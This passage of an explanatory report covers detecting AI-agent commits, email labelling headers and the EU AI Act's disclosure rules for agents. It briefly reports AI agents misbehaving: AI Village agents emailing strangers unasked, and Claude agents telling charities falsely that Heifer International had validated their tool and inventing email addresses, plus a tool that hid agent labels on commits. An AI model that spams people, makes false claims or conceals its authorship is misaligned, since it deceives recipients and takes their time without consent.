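The detector would have the same AUC in all three rows. Horikawa and colleagues' results for single agents include a more extreme example, from a different detector based on 32 measurements such as message length. It had its highest AUC, 0.904, on Devin's commits, but Devin made so few commits that a flagged one had less than a one in a thousand chance of being Devin's.

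Tom can't learn much from an unflagged commit either. Of the 9,117 commits that the detector does not flag at Priya's firm, 297 (3.3 per cent) are from agents. If he checks only the flagged ones, he will miss half of the commits he is looking for.

The true precision may be better than 33 per cent, because some of the "human" commits that the detector flagged probably came from agents whose labels were missing. Horikawa and colleagues warn that "human" in their data means only that they found no recognised signature. The test also can't show how well a detector would do on commits that never had a label, such as those made in undercover mode, because its agent commits came from people who left their labels on, and people who turn them off may work differently.

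### What the detector recognises

Most of the signal comes from the commit message. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. TF-IDF did just as well with only the messages (0.859), but fell to 0.716 with only the code. The size of the change was the next most useful evidence.

Horikawa and colleagues also compared agent commits with human commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month. For Claude Code, the AUC of the TF-IDF detector dropped from 0.860 to 0.600, and that of the detector with 32 measurements dropped to 0.543, close to guessing. The detectors had mostly learned to recognise long messages and large changes, so the people they wrongly flag will often be careful contributors who explain their work at length, as most maintainers ask. Human messages have also been growing longer, so the difference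 in length may shrink.

Horikawa and colleagues also tested a more capable AI model, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol. They gave it sixteen labelled examples and asked it to score a sample of 4,000 commits. It reached an AUC of 0.802, about the same as the simpler detectors on that sample. At the real share of agent commits, its precision would have been about 14 per cent.

Agents absent from the training data are harder to detect. When the researchers left out Claude Code, TF-IDF had an AUC of 0.524 on its commits. The detector with 32 measurements reached 0.702, but at a threshold chosen for the agents in its training data, it found only one in two hundred Claude Code commits. Copilot was nearly as hard to recognise. Cursor, Devin and Jules were much easier, with AUCs of 0.89 or more, although those results rest on few commits. Their AUCs may also be high because the training data was full of Claude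 Code's long messages.

The same detector's results also changed over time. A detector trained on data from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot that July, 0.61 the following May and 0.78 in August 2026. One likely reason is that Copilot's use of a standard line, "Initial plan", varied, and the researchers had not masked that line for this detector. It appeared in 26.3 per cent of Copilot's messages in February 2026, 8.8 per cent in April and a larger share again later.

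### Can a detector correct the counts?

Researchers might hope that errors on single commits average out in a large count. In principle they can correct for them. Let *f* be the share of all commits that the detector flags, *r* its recall and *a* the share of human commits that it flags by mistake. The true share of agent commits is then

(*f* − *a*) / (*r* − *a*).

For Priya's firm, *f* is 8.8 per cent, *r* is 49.7 and *a* is 6.3, and the formula gives back 5.9 per cent.

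This only works if the researchers know *a* precisely. If human habits had changed a little and the rate of mistaken flags were really 5 per cent, the answer would be 8.6 per cent, and at 7.5 per cent it would be about 3.2 per cent. Errors of this size are quite possible, because messages are getting longer and detectors lose accuracy as tools change. A detector trained last year could show agent use doubling when people had only started writing longer messages. Counts of labels are therefore still the better evidence, even though they are too low.

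### Higher scores on easier tasks

Two studies by Ghaleb report results that sound far better. In one of them, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), Ghaleb trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. It identified which agent had made each one with an F1 score of 97.2 per cent. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

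The classifier had to identify which of five agents had made each of 33,580 pull requests. None came from humans, so the test did not measure how often it would mistake human work for an agent's. Codex had made 64.9 per cent of the pull requests, so always answering "Codex" would have been right that often. The average score gives larger groups more weight, so the result for Claude Code, which had made only 458 pull requests, barely affects it. The classifier recognised 57 per cent of those and mistook many of the rest for Devin's.

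A pull request also contains more evidence than a commit does. It has a title, a description and often several commit messages, all of which help a detector that relies on writing style.

*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) made the task harder by adding 6,618 pull requests that a public dataset lists as human. It also removed the agents' names, links and trailers before training. The resulting classifier separated AI from human pull requests with an F1 of 0.89, or 0.85 using only the title and description. The F1 was 0.81 when the test was limited to projects that had both kinds and no project was used for both training and testing.

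These figures come from samples that were half AI and half human. If the detector misclassified 11 per cent of each kind, its F1 would be about 0.89. In a set of 10,000 pull requests, 590 of them from agents, it would then correctly flag 525 and wrongly flag 1,035. Its precision would be 34 per cent, almost the same as that of the best commit detector. The gap between the two studies' headline results is therefore mostly due to the different shares of AI work in their samples.

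Averaging F1 over both kinds of commit can also make a detector look better at finding agent commits than it is. Horikawa and colleagues' best detector has an F1 of about 0.40 on agent commits. Its average across agent and human commits, weighted by the number of each, is 0.919, because nearly all the commits are human and the detector is usually right about those.

AgenTag found that Codex writes the shortest commit messages of the five agents, correcting the first study's conclusion that Codex stood out for long, multi-line ones. The first study had measured how much each feature helped to tell agents apart, but not whether a high or low value pointed to a particular agent, and short messages can be as distinctive as long ones. Trailers had also inflated the line counts because they take up lines of their own. Before Ghaleb removed them, 55 per cent of Copilot's messages counted as multi-line,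 compared with 2 per cent afterwards.

Removing the labels made little difference to how well AgenTag recognised Codex or Copilot, but its F1 for Claude Code fell from 0.717 to 0.446 when it had only the text. Claude Code, the hardest agent to recognise without labels, also accounts for the most labelled commits, so the counts depend on its labels more than on any other agent's.

For someone cleaning up a dataset, the most useful finding is that some mislabelled pull requests can be found without machine learning. Ghaleb searched the 6,618 "human" pull requests for plain evidence of AI, such as a trailer naming a tool, and found it in 334 of them (5 per cent). The dataset had labelled these as human because they came from people's accounts. The detector tended to give them high scores even though it had no access to that evidence. Of the 87 pull requests it rated as almost certainly AI-made,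 39 per cent contained such evidence. This is good evidence that the detector picks up real signs of AI use, even if its flags are often wrong.

### The open-tv dispute

Maintainers often have to judge a single contribution with little proof of how it was made, as in a case described by Horikawa and colleagues. Open-tv, since renamed Fred TV, is a free app for watching television over the internet. In *Fred TV*, its developer, Fredolx, describes building it alone and without pay for two years. A contributor sent the project a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. None of the commits had an agent's signature. The maintainer closed the pull request as likely AI-generated, and the contributor replied that they had used AI tools only for autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment.

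The maintainer could check how large the change was, whether it was labelled and whether the code worked. He could also ask why an ordinary feature needed changes to 95 files, and he would have had good reason to refuse the change if the contributor couldn't answer. But he couldn't establish who or what had written the code, because a person might have worked on it for months before sending it all at once. The 240 endorsements don't help settle this, because those users could see only the same public page.

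A detector wouldn't have settled the dispute. Detectors treat a change's large size as one sign of AI authorship, and the maintainer could already see that this change was large. Even a full recording of the contributor's screen might have left them arguing about what counts as AI use. Modern autocompletion can write whole blocks of code, so the contributor's account could be true even if much of the text came from an AI. Ghostty's rule would require the contributor to disclose that help, but other projects' rules would not.

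A maintainer can close a pull request without proving that AI wrote it. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Steve Ruiz (2026), who runs the drawing tool tldraw, announced that the project would automatically close pull requests from outsiders because of a flood of poor AI-made ones. He thought the public discussion about recognising AI code missed the point, since he uses AI tools himself and tldraw already accepts code written with them. This policy avoids false accusations of AI use, but it also turns away good contributors.

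Other projects have rules they can enforce only if they know whether AI wrote something. Jellyfin, a free media server, prohibits AI-written text in pull request descriptions, comments and forum posts. Detectors do best on descriptions, so a tool could help Jellyfin's maintainers decide which ones to look at, but it would be wrong too often to justify rejecting anyone on its score alone.

### What voluntary labels can do

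The people who label their agents' work are mostly those who want to be open about it and those who have never changed the default settings. Labels help maintainers find both. A maintainer can ask an open contributor what the agent did and expect an honest answer. A contributor who didn't notice the label may not have read the rest of the change closely either. The 334 pull requests that Ghaleb found probably come from both groups.

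People who have a reason to hide their use of AI can leave the label out, and few of the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied disclosed AI use. A missing label therefore does not show whether somebody used AI to make a change.

Detectors can help a maintainer decide which commits to read first. Horikawa and colleagues found that among the 1 per cent of commits with the highest scores, 31.6 per cent were from agents, more than five times the usual rate. However, a maintainer who read only those commits would see about 5 per cent of all agent commits. Ghaleb likewise recommends using AgenTag's flags for unfamiliar agents to send work for review rather than to decide who wrote it.

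Even if a contributor ignores a disclosure rule, the rule lets maintainers ban them if proof that they used an agent later emerges. Without the rule, the contributor would have done nothing wrong by keeping quiet. The proof usually has to come from outside the commit, such as from an admission or a forgotten link to an agent's session.

Sanctions also need to target the right people. The leaked code showed that Anthropic's tool hid labels, but not which employees had used it or on whose projects. Joeyh pointed to Anthropic's public GitHub page as a list of people to ban. Banning everyone on it would punish employees who had never sent an unlabelled commit.

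Horikawa and colleagues advise maintainers who need to know which commits came from agents to require disclosure, for example with an automatic check for a trailer. Such a check can catch people who forget to disclose, but not people who answer falsely. If a project requires every contributor to say whether they used an agent, as picoclaw does, anyone who wrongly denies it can't call that an oversight.

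## Email sent by AI agents

A software project can ask contributors about their use of AI before anyone reads their work, but someone with a public email address can't ask this of strangers before they write. The label arrives with the message, when the agent has already taken up some of the recipient's time. In December 2025, a group of agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails. At least one was very clearly labelled, and its recipient was furious.

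### The AI Village emails

The AI Village is an experiment by Sage, a non-profit, in which AI models from several companies each have a computer and a Gmail address, and share a group chat and a goal. For the week of 22 December 2025, the project's co-creator Adam Binksmith asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could, and said that an act would count only if the person confirmed that they appreciated it.

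The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to developers and educators. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts of kindness, according to the project's own account, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). They checked that each email had gone out by looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then for the message in the Sent folder. The only confirmed warm reply came from a woman with a chair-caning business.

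One of the emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the web's usual text encoding. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used logs on the project's website to reconstruct how the agent sent it. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of one of his GitHub commits, which displays the address in the commit's author field. It then used Gmail's web page, clicking and typing as a person would, and took several sessions to fill in the address, the subject and six paragraphs of thanks.

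The message identified its sender in four places. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", the address was claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org, and the signature gave the model's name and a link to the AI Village. Below that was a notice that Pike was interacting with an AI system and that the project published all conversations with it by default. The project's mail system, rather than the agent, may have added the notice, since it doesn't appear in a screenshot of another agent's sent email.

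Pike responded on the social network Bluesky with a post full of swearing that attacked the money and resources going into AI and objected to "vile machines" thanking him for striving for simpler software. He added, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, replied to the thank-you email he received with the single word "Stop." Dan Abramov, another developer, told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness and asked them to confirm that they had discussed it.

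The agents probably learned of these complaints on the day after Christmas. The project's account says an agent read them at 18:10 on Christmas Day, which would mean the agents emailed Pike half an hour after learning that people objected. But the agent's log shows that the email to van Rossum went out at 18:28, so he can't have complained about it by 18:10. An AI model wrote the account, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies.

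On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. They switched to preparing code contributions, and 37 minutes later he ruled out pull requests and comments on GitHub too. Willison at first thought an instruction was a weak remedy when the project could have disabled their email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could sign up for free webmail elsewhere.

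The project later added a stronger check. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, an agent must now submit the recipient and the text to the staff before it contacts a real person. The staff approve the request only if the message should provide substantial value to the recipient. Agents don't need approval to answer people who write to them or to contact AIs outside the project.

### What the label did for Pike

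The label worked in one respect. Pike knew at once that an AI had written to him. Within a day, Willison had followed the link to the organisation responsible and published a full account of what its agent did. In the matplotlib case, nobody publicly identified the operator.

But Pike objected to getting the message at all, and a notice he could read only after the email arrived couldn't help with that. The project therefore changed who decides whether to send an email, a remedy that doesn't involve labels. Staff approval isn't strictly consent, because the staff judge on the recipient's behalf, but it meets Willison's main demand that a person decide whether to take up a stranger's time. Willison (2026) made the same demand after an agent in another experiment sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to correct its mistakes.

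Naming the model also led some people to blame Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. Willison saw comments from people outraged that the company would email strangers like this. The address and link pointed to the AI Village, but "Claude" was the name people recognised.

An email that correctly names its writer can also contain false claims. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes two weeks in 2025 when the project's Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of them containing errors or made-up claims. The agents had built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and the only charity that answered, Heifer International, turned it down twice. In later emails, the agents told other charities that Heifer had validated the tool and was using it worldwide. Only a few dozen emails reached anybody, because the agents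 had made up most of the addresses.

### From, Sender and Auto-Submitted

Email already has fields for saying who wrote a message and who sent it. The standard *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008) defines From as the mailbox of the "person(s) or system(s) responsible for the writing of the message" and Sender as the mailbox of whoever transmitted it. In the standard's example, a secretary sends a message for somebody else, so the author's mailbox goes in From and the secretary's in Sender.

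The example fits an agent that has its own mailbox and uses it to send what Priya has decided to tell the customer. Priya belongs in From and the agent in Sender. If the agent both writes and sends the email, From should name only the agent. But if the agent works inside Priya's mailbox, there is only one mailbox to name. The standard advises leaving out Sender when the author and transmitter are the same, so the email looks like one she typed.

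In August 2025, people on a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, discussed whether the Sender field already covers AI assistants. Adam Sobieski was pleasantly surprised that it might. John Levine saw nothing to stop people from trying it, since they had "been sending mail that's handled by scripts forever". Sender can show that a second party was involved, but not that the second party is an AI, because a program's mailbox looks exactly like a person's.

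The Auto-Submitted header comes closer, but the official list of its values, IANA's *Auto-Submitted Header Field Keywords* (2008, last updated 2009), has none for AI. Moore defined three of the four values, and the fourth marks alerts from Sieve, a mail-filtering language. In the list, a missing header is equivalent to "no", meaning that a human created the message. An agent's email without the header therefore counts as human, just as an unlabelled commit does in most counts.

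Moore does allow a comment in brackets that gives the reason for automatic sending, so an agent's email could carry this line today:

```
Auto-Submitted: auto-generated (written and sent by an AI agent)
```

A curious recipient could find the comment among the hidden headers, but no program has to act on it. The header would also keep Priya's agent from learning that the customer was away until Monday, because out-of-office programs shouldn't answer a message that carries it. The same rule would end any exchange between two agents that both followed it, so a developer whose agent books meetings with other people's agents has a good reason to leave the header off.

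### Proposals for a new header

Anybody can invent an email header, because Resnick's standard permits fields that it doesn't define. It leaves them "uninterpreted", so an invented header does nothing until the developers of receiving programs agree on what it means. Several people have proposed a header for agents or for the software that writes email. In the 2025 discussion, Sobieski sketched a "From-Agent: assistant" line to go with the person's address.

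Chuang and Gustafsson's Agent-of header is the most developed proposal. A companion header, Agent-attribution, can describe more complicated arrangements of responsibility and is meant to be read only by programs. If one agent starts another, the new agent should also receive the responsible person's details.

Chuang and Gustafsson also try to stop an agent from naming somebody else as its owner. A receiving system may rely on the named person only if that person's address and the signature on the email belong to the same organisation's domain. If Priya's agent writes from agents.example.com, it can name priya@example.com. If it writes from the domain of a company that rents out mailboxes for agents, the check fails unless Priya's firm also signs the message. The signature must also cover the new Agent-of header. The signature on Levine's message to the mailing list covers ten listed fields,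 including From and Subject, so a receiving system couldn't rely on an Agent-of line added to that message.

The draft is experimental, and its two authors submitted it outside the IETF's own process for agreeing standards. It expires on 21 December 2026 unless they renew it. A different proposal, *The "HeaderWrittenBy" and "SendingSoftware" Mail Header Fields* (Sims, 2025), would add a header naming the program that composed a message. That draft was due to expire on 14 June 2026. Its header would not have identified the agent that emailed Pike, since the agent wrote the message in Gmail and the header would presumably have named Gmail.

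The IETF has the same problem on its own mailing lists. Farrell and Feng wrote *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (2026) after one of them dismissed the other's emails as LLM output. Feng, who isn't a native English speaker, decides what to say, has an AI draft it in English, revises the draft and sends it personally. None of the headers would apply to these messages, and the From field is correct. Farrell argues that readers who suspect a message is mostly AI output can't be confident that they are talking to the person named, and may reasonably treat it as spam. Both recommend that the IETF write guidelines, but they disagree about whether it would be good if AI-assisted messages showed no signs of AI use.

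### The agent's own address or the user's mailbox

An agent's own address works as a label only if somebody chooses one that shows the sender is an AI. Jones (2026), in *my bot pen pal*, describes checking replies to a science newsletter and noticing that the most thoughtful ones came from "Hector", seconds after each issue went out. Only an internet search for the domain, coze.email, revealed that it belonged to an AI assistant service. Hector's address used a person's name, whereas the agent that wrote to Pike had an address with a model's name.

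An operator's instructions can also affect what an agent discloses in its emails. In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published an email that began by stating that its sender was an autonomous Claude agent and "not a person operating one". According to *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026), the agent had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, and its rules included not borrowing its operator's identity and not claiming to be human. These are sensible rules against deception, but an agent that applied the rule about its operator's identity strictly might also leave out whom to complain to.

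When an agent has its own address, replies go to the agent. Abramov's complaint went to an agent's inbox, and Binksmith writes that the project's agents often don't read or act on incoming mail. Moore anticipated a version of this problem in 2004 and recommended that an automatic email service put an address in From that reaches its human maintainer. Agent-of would serve the same purpose while leaving From for the agent's address.

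When an agent sends email from the user's mailbox, replies reach a person, but the recipient sees no label unless the agent or the user adds one. Judging only by style, Sloan (2026) reports in *Laying it on thick* a sharp rise in promotional emails that look as if someone asked an AI to find 500 people, write each a personal message and send them all from the user's account. Sloan considers these worse than an ordinary mass mailing because each one fakes a personal interest in the recipient.

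The software makes either arrangement easy. Agno, a toolkit for building agents, expanded its Gmail functions in March 2026. According to Agno's *Automate the full Gmail workflow with new tools and service account authentication* (2026), an agent can now read mail, write drafts and send replies. Priya would be able to read a draft before it went out, but not a reply the agent sent itself. The customer would see her address on both.

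Gmail can show when someone other than the owner sent a message from a mailbox, although Google built this feature for people. When a chief executive's assistant replies from the executive's mailbox, Gmail identifies the assistant by default. Google's *New controls for displaying sender attribution for shared mailboxes* (2020) introduced settings that let users hide this, and let administrators hide it for a whole organisation. A firm that gave its agent an account and delegate access to a mailbox could presumably have the agent's name shown on everything it sent, unless someone changed the setting.

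Some companies sell labelling as a feature. MultiMail's *Machine-Readable AI Disclosure for Every Email Your Agent Sends* describes a mail service for agents that adds an X-AI-Generated header, a visible notice, and a signed header identifying the operator. Because the service adds these labels, the agent can't leave them out. But MultiMail invented both headers, so a recipient's mail program can use them only if it is written to recognise them.

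### Following one email

Suppose the customer, Lena, complained by email about the wrong total, and Priya's agent answers with every kind of label:

```
From: Invoice Assistant <assistant@agents.example.com>
Agent-of: priya@example.com
Auto-Submitted: auto-replied
Subject: Re: Wrong total on my invoice

This email was written and sent by an AI agent.

Your invoice was one cent too high. We have corrected it.

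Invoice Assistant, AI agent for Priya Nair
```

The hidden headers may be removed before an email reaches its recipient. Many firms send automatic mail through an outside delivery service. A developer commenting on *Add RFC 3834 Auto-Submitted header to emails by default*, a proposal for the web framework Django, warned that most of these services restrict which headers they accept. Some silently remove the others, and some reject the whole message.

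If Lena receives the email intact, what happens next depends on how she passes it on.

| What Lena does | Agent-of and Auto-Submitted | Notice at the top | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies and quotes the email | Lost | Stays in the quoted text | Usually stays in the quoted text |
| Forwards it in the ordinary way | Lost | Stays | Stays |
| Forwards it as an attachment | Stay inside the attachment | Stays | Stays |
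| Resends it unchanged | Stay | Stays | Stays |
| Pastes the middle sentences into a new email | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The headers disappear in an ordinary forward because, under Resnick's standard, a forwarded email is a new message from the person forwarding it, with the old one as its text. Mail programs usually copy a few details into that text, such as the original sender and date, so the agent's name and address often remain there. Resending a message instead keeps all the original fields and adds "Resent" ones, but few people do this.

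A reply includes the identifier of the message it answers, so Lena's mail program can find the agent's email if it still has a copy. The reply doesn't carry over the agent's headers, and it shouldn't, because Lena wrote it.

The notice lasts longer than the headers because it is ordinary text, so it can also make a person's email look like the agent's. If Priya takes over the conversation and writes to Lena herself, the agent's notice may still be in the quoted text below her message. A program that searched whole emails for the notice would attribute Priya's message to the agent. A program that looked for the Agent-of header would avoid this mistake, but it would miss the agent's words in an email that Lena had forwarded to her accountant.

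A notice at the top of an email, as in the European Union's example of an email from an agent, is less likely to be lost when someone quotes only part of the message. Some mail programs leave out the signature when they quote a message, and people who trim a long email tend to cut the end. Pike's notice came last, below the signature, where it was most at risk. Neither position helps if Lena copies only the two sentences about her invoice, and whoever receives them will reasonably assume she wrote them.

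A screenshot of an email preserves visible labels but not hidden headers. The copy of the email that Willison published, as it appeared in Pike's inbox, shows the sender's name and address, the signature and the notice, so everyone who joined the argument could see that an AI had sent it.

### Whether mail programs use the labels

Automatic responders use the Auto-Submitted header, the official signal for automatic mail, but it isn't enough to identify such mail. *How to detect automatically generated emails* (2018) describes a detector written to avoid sending automatic replies to automatic mail and run on about 100,000 messages. It reports that recognising automatic messages reliably was difficult.

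Gmail doesn't appear to support Agent-of yet, even though both people who proposed it work at Google. The draft lets receiving systems decide how much weight to give the header, so a provider could display it, filter on it or ignore it. Individuals can already filter on it with the older tools Levine mentioned, such as procmail and Sieve, which can sort mail by any header. A rule blocking all mail from agentvillage.org would have stopped the email Pike received, but he would have needed to know about the AI Village first.

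A shared header would let people refuse all declared agent mail before seeing any of it, which a notice inside a message can't do. But, like the kernel's tag, it would mostly burden the people who used it honestly. The promoters Sloan describes wouldn't add a line that sent their emails to spam, so the filter would miss them and catch Priya's agent, which was only trying to tell Lena that her invoice was right.

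## The European Union's rules for agents' messages and text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required an AI agent to disclose that it is an AI when it writes to somebody in the EU. Article 50 also has rules for text that an agent produces and for text that somebody publishes, so one piece of work may need several labels or none.

The article is short, and most of the detail about agents comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026), which explain the article in 155 paragraphs. The guidelines are non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say (paragraph 5). The authorities that enforce the Act will probably follow the guidelines until a court disagrees.

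### Providers and deployers

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. Anthropic is the provider of Claude Code, and Priya's firm is a deployer when she uses it at work. If the firm built its own agent to answer customers and ran it under its own name, it would be a provider too, even if the model inside came from another company.

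| Rule | Who must comply | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with an AI |
| Article 50(2) | Provider | Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it |
| Article 50(4) | Deployer | Visibly label deepfakes and some published text |

The matplotlib incident fits this scheme badly. OpenClaw is free software, and paragraph 23 of the Commission's guidelines gives free systems no exemption from Article 50, but paragraph 24 exempts free components that are not a complete AI system. OpenClaw can't work without a model from elsewhere, so its developers could argue that they supply only a component. The operator assembled the system but called it a social experiment, and may not be a deployer, because people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. The operator might count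 as a provider for having put the agent into service, but the guidelines' examples of providers are all companies or other organisations.

### What an agent must disclose

Article 50(1) covers AI systems that are meant to interact directly with people. The Commission interprets "interact" broadly in paragraph 30. An exchange counts even if it takes place by email, consists of one message and one reply, or begins with the AI. Ordinary out-of-office replies aren't covered because they don't use AI.

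Paragraph 31 applies this to agents, which must disclose that they are artificial and also "the person on whose behalf they are acting". The second requirement would have helped Scott Shambaugh, who knew he was dealing with an AI but not whose it was. This requirement also goes further than Article 50(1), which only requires that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission justifies the addition by the need for accountability when somebody delegates authority to an agent. However, a provider fined for leaving out the person's name could ask a court whether the law requires it.

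Anthropic can't know in advance whether a particular customer will use Claude Code alone or let it communicate with other people. In such cases, the Commission expects the provider to build and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person.

The disclosure must be easy to see. Paragraph 36 gives the example of an agent's email with an AI label at the top. Paragraph 38 lists methods that are not enough on their own, including terms and conditions, web addresses, metadata or watermarks that the reader can't see, and vague words such as "assistant". In the fully labelled email that Priya's agent sent to Lena, the hidden Agent-of and Auto-Submitted headers and the sender's name, "Invoice Assistant", would therefore not count. The notice at the top would count, as would the signature, "AI agent for Priya Nair", which is the only visible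 line that names the person responsible.

One clear notice before the first exchange is usually sufficient. Paragraph 40 makes an exception for situations where people are more easily misled, such as complaints handling. Lena was complaining about an invoice, so an agent that exchanged ten emails with her would probably have to remind her during the exchange that she was writing to a machine. It would also have to tell her the truth if she asked.

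Providers can skip the disclosure when it is obvious that a person is dealing with an AI. Paragraph 45 applies this exception to coding assistants available only to professional developers, but limits it to cases with "almost no doubt left". Priya knows that she is using an agent, but if it answers Tom's review comments through her account, he doesn't know that he is dealing with one.

The duty also does not apply when a person mediates between the agent and the recipient, as when customer service staff use AI to help them write. The Commission warns that it is not enough that a human could step in. Where a service mixes human and AI replies, the AI-written ones need a disclosure unless people have "properly reviewed and sent" them as the recipient's main contact. Moore made a similar distinction for the Auto-Submitted header.

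### Marks that software can read

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Paragraph 63 of the Commission's guidelines applies this requirement to anything an agent produces that people can perceive as text, but not to its reasoning or its clicks in a browser. Under paragraph 70, people must also have some means of detecting the mark.

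These marks show that an AI made something but not who used the AI. Under paragraph 94, providers should not process information about the content's creator for this purpose, for data protection reasons. An agent's email may need to name Priya in its visible notice, but the mark in its text should therefore contain no information about her.

The main exclusions for written work are:

- **Source code** (paragraph 68), which may include comments that form an integral part of it.
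- **Messages between machines** (paragraph 68), as long as no person sees them.
- **Very short outputs** (paragraph 68), such as single words and image captions.
- **Standard editing** (paragraphs 90 to 92), such as correcting grammar. AI translations are also exempt, but summaries and substantial rewriting are not.
- **Some internal business output** (paragraph 87), if it is strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals inside the organisations involved will see it, and safeguards keep it from getting out.

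The business exclusion doesn't apply to AI systems offered to the public or to consumers, so a tool like Claude Code probably can't rely on it, even when a customer uses the tool only on private work. A firm that built an agent solely for its own engineers would have a better case.

The exclusion for code covers most of what coding agents produce. The Commission argues in paragraph 67 that the rule exists to protect people from deception, and that content people aren't meant to interpret or act on doesn't raise that problem. This is reasonable for code that only a computer will read. It's less convincing for code under review, because Tom has to interpret Priya's change before deciding whether to accept it, and maintainers have wanted labels largely to help them do this.

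### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify how providers should mark text, but a voluntary code published on 10 June 2026 supplies much of that detail. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments, according to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code adds no duties beyond the Act, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies.

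*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by the experts Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, sets different rules for text depending on whether it can carry metadata. Text in a PDF, a Word document or a web page file is "containerised" and can carry it. Signatories must record in the metadata whether the content is AI-generated, with a digital signature and, where possible, the time. They must also add an invisible watermark. Free-form text, such as the words in a chat window, can't carry metadata, so signatories mark it only with the watermark.

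The code does not require watermarks on short text. It sets the limit at 200 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, or roughly 150 words according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). A short message contains too few word choices for a detector to find the watermark's pattern reliably. Critics objected that watermarking must make a model's writing worse because it changes the model's word choices. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts.

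If an agent writes the one-page report for Priya's accounts department as a Word file, the file gets signed metadata, and also a watermark if the report is longer than about 150 words. Copying two paragraphs into an email keeps the watermark but loses the metadata. If those paragraphs are short, a detector may not find the watermark.

The "Non-removal of markings" commitment in Bontcheva and colleagues' code is weaker than its title suggests. Signatories must make their best efforts to keep metadata marks on content that people feed into their systems. They must also use their terms or documentation to ban users from deliberately removing metadata marks, except for purposes such as security audits and research. They must not sell tools for getting around machine-readable marks. The code acknowledges that nobody can guarantee users will obey the ban. Providers of free software need only warn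 users in the documentation.

These rules do not protect a co-author trailer, because it is not signed metadata of the kind the code describes and the guidelines mostly exclude the work it is attached to. ComfyUI can therefore keep rejecting commits that credit an agent, and a developer who turns off Claude Code's trailer is unlikely to break a ban that follows the code's wording.

#### Detecting the marks

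Signatories must offer a free way to detect their marks, though small providers may charge for heavy use. Signatories may limit detection of watermarks in free-form text to verified experts, including authorities, journalists and researchers, because the results can mislead. A maintainer like Tom may therefore be unable to check a suspicious pull request description for a watermark. Each provider's watermark needs its own detector, so the code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for instance through a shared service or a public signal in the content that points to the right detector.

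The code also covers detectors that work without any mark, like the commit detectors that Horikawa and colleagues tested. The drafters judged these detectors not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements and made them optional.

Anthropic's marking is an early example of how this works. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company marks text with a watermark and some image files with signed metadata. The "all" in the title is too strong. According to Anthropic, the marks apply worldwide to supported models, including in Claude Code and in products that other developers build on Claude, but some features may not support every kind of mark. When Anthropic wrote this, it was still working on adding marks to earlier models. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* also describes the policy as narrower than the coverage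 of it suggested.

The public tool described in Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* reads the signed metadata in files but does not check text. Detection of the text watermark was in private preview for eligible organisations. Even a successful detection would be of limited help to Tom, because the watermark does not identify a person, organisation or conversation. According to Android Authority, the watermark is also weaker in code and factual writing, where there are fewer words to choose from. If somebody asks Claude to proofread their own text, only the corrections carry the watermark.

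### Text for the public

Article 50(4) requires the deployer to label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public about a matter of public interest. In paragraph 131, the Commission treats text as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of people can read it, which excludes private correspondence and a company's internal network. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and economic developments. Advertising is generally outside the rule unless it makes claims about subjects such as health or sustainability.

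Suppose Priya's firm has an agent write an article for its website explaining a change in sales tax. The article needs a visible label unless a person has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. Paragraph 134 requires the reviewer to know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check or quick approval is not enough. Under paragraph 136, the article loses its exemption from labelling if an agent makes substantive changes after the reviewer has signed off.

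The firm should also publish contact details for whoever is responsible. This rule is the closest to what many kernel developers wanted, because a reader of a reviewed article may never learn that AI wrote it but can find out who is responsible for it.

The code asks deployers to put the letters "AI" near the headline or at the start of the text. It provides free icons, including versions with the words "generated" and "modified". In user tests, icons with a clear text label did better than those without. For reviewed text, companies that don't already have editorial procedures must write some, but they don't have to keep a record of each review. If an authority doubted that anyone had checked the sales tax article, it would therefore have little to look at beyond the firm's policy and the article itself.

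### A commit, a pull request and two emails

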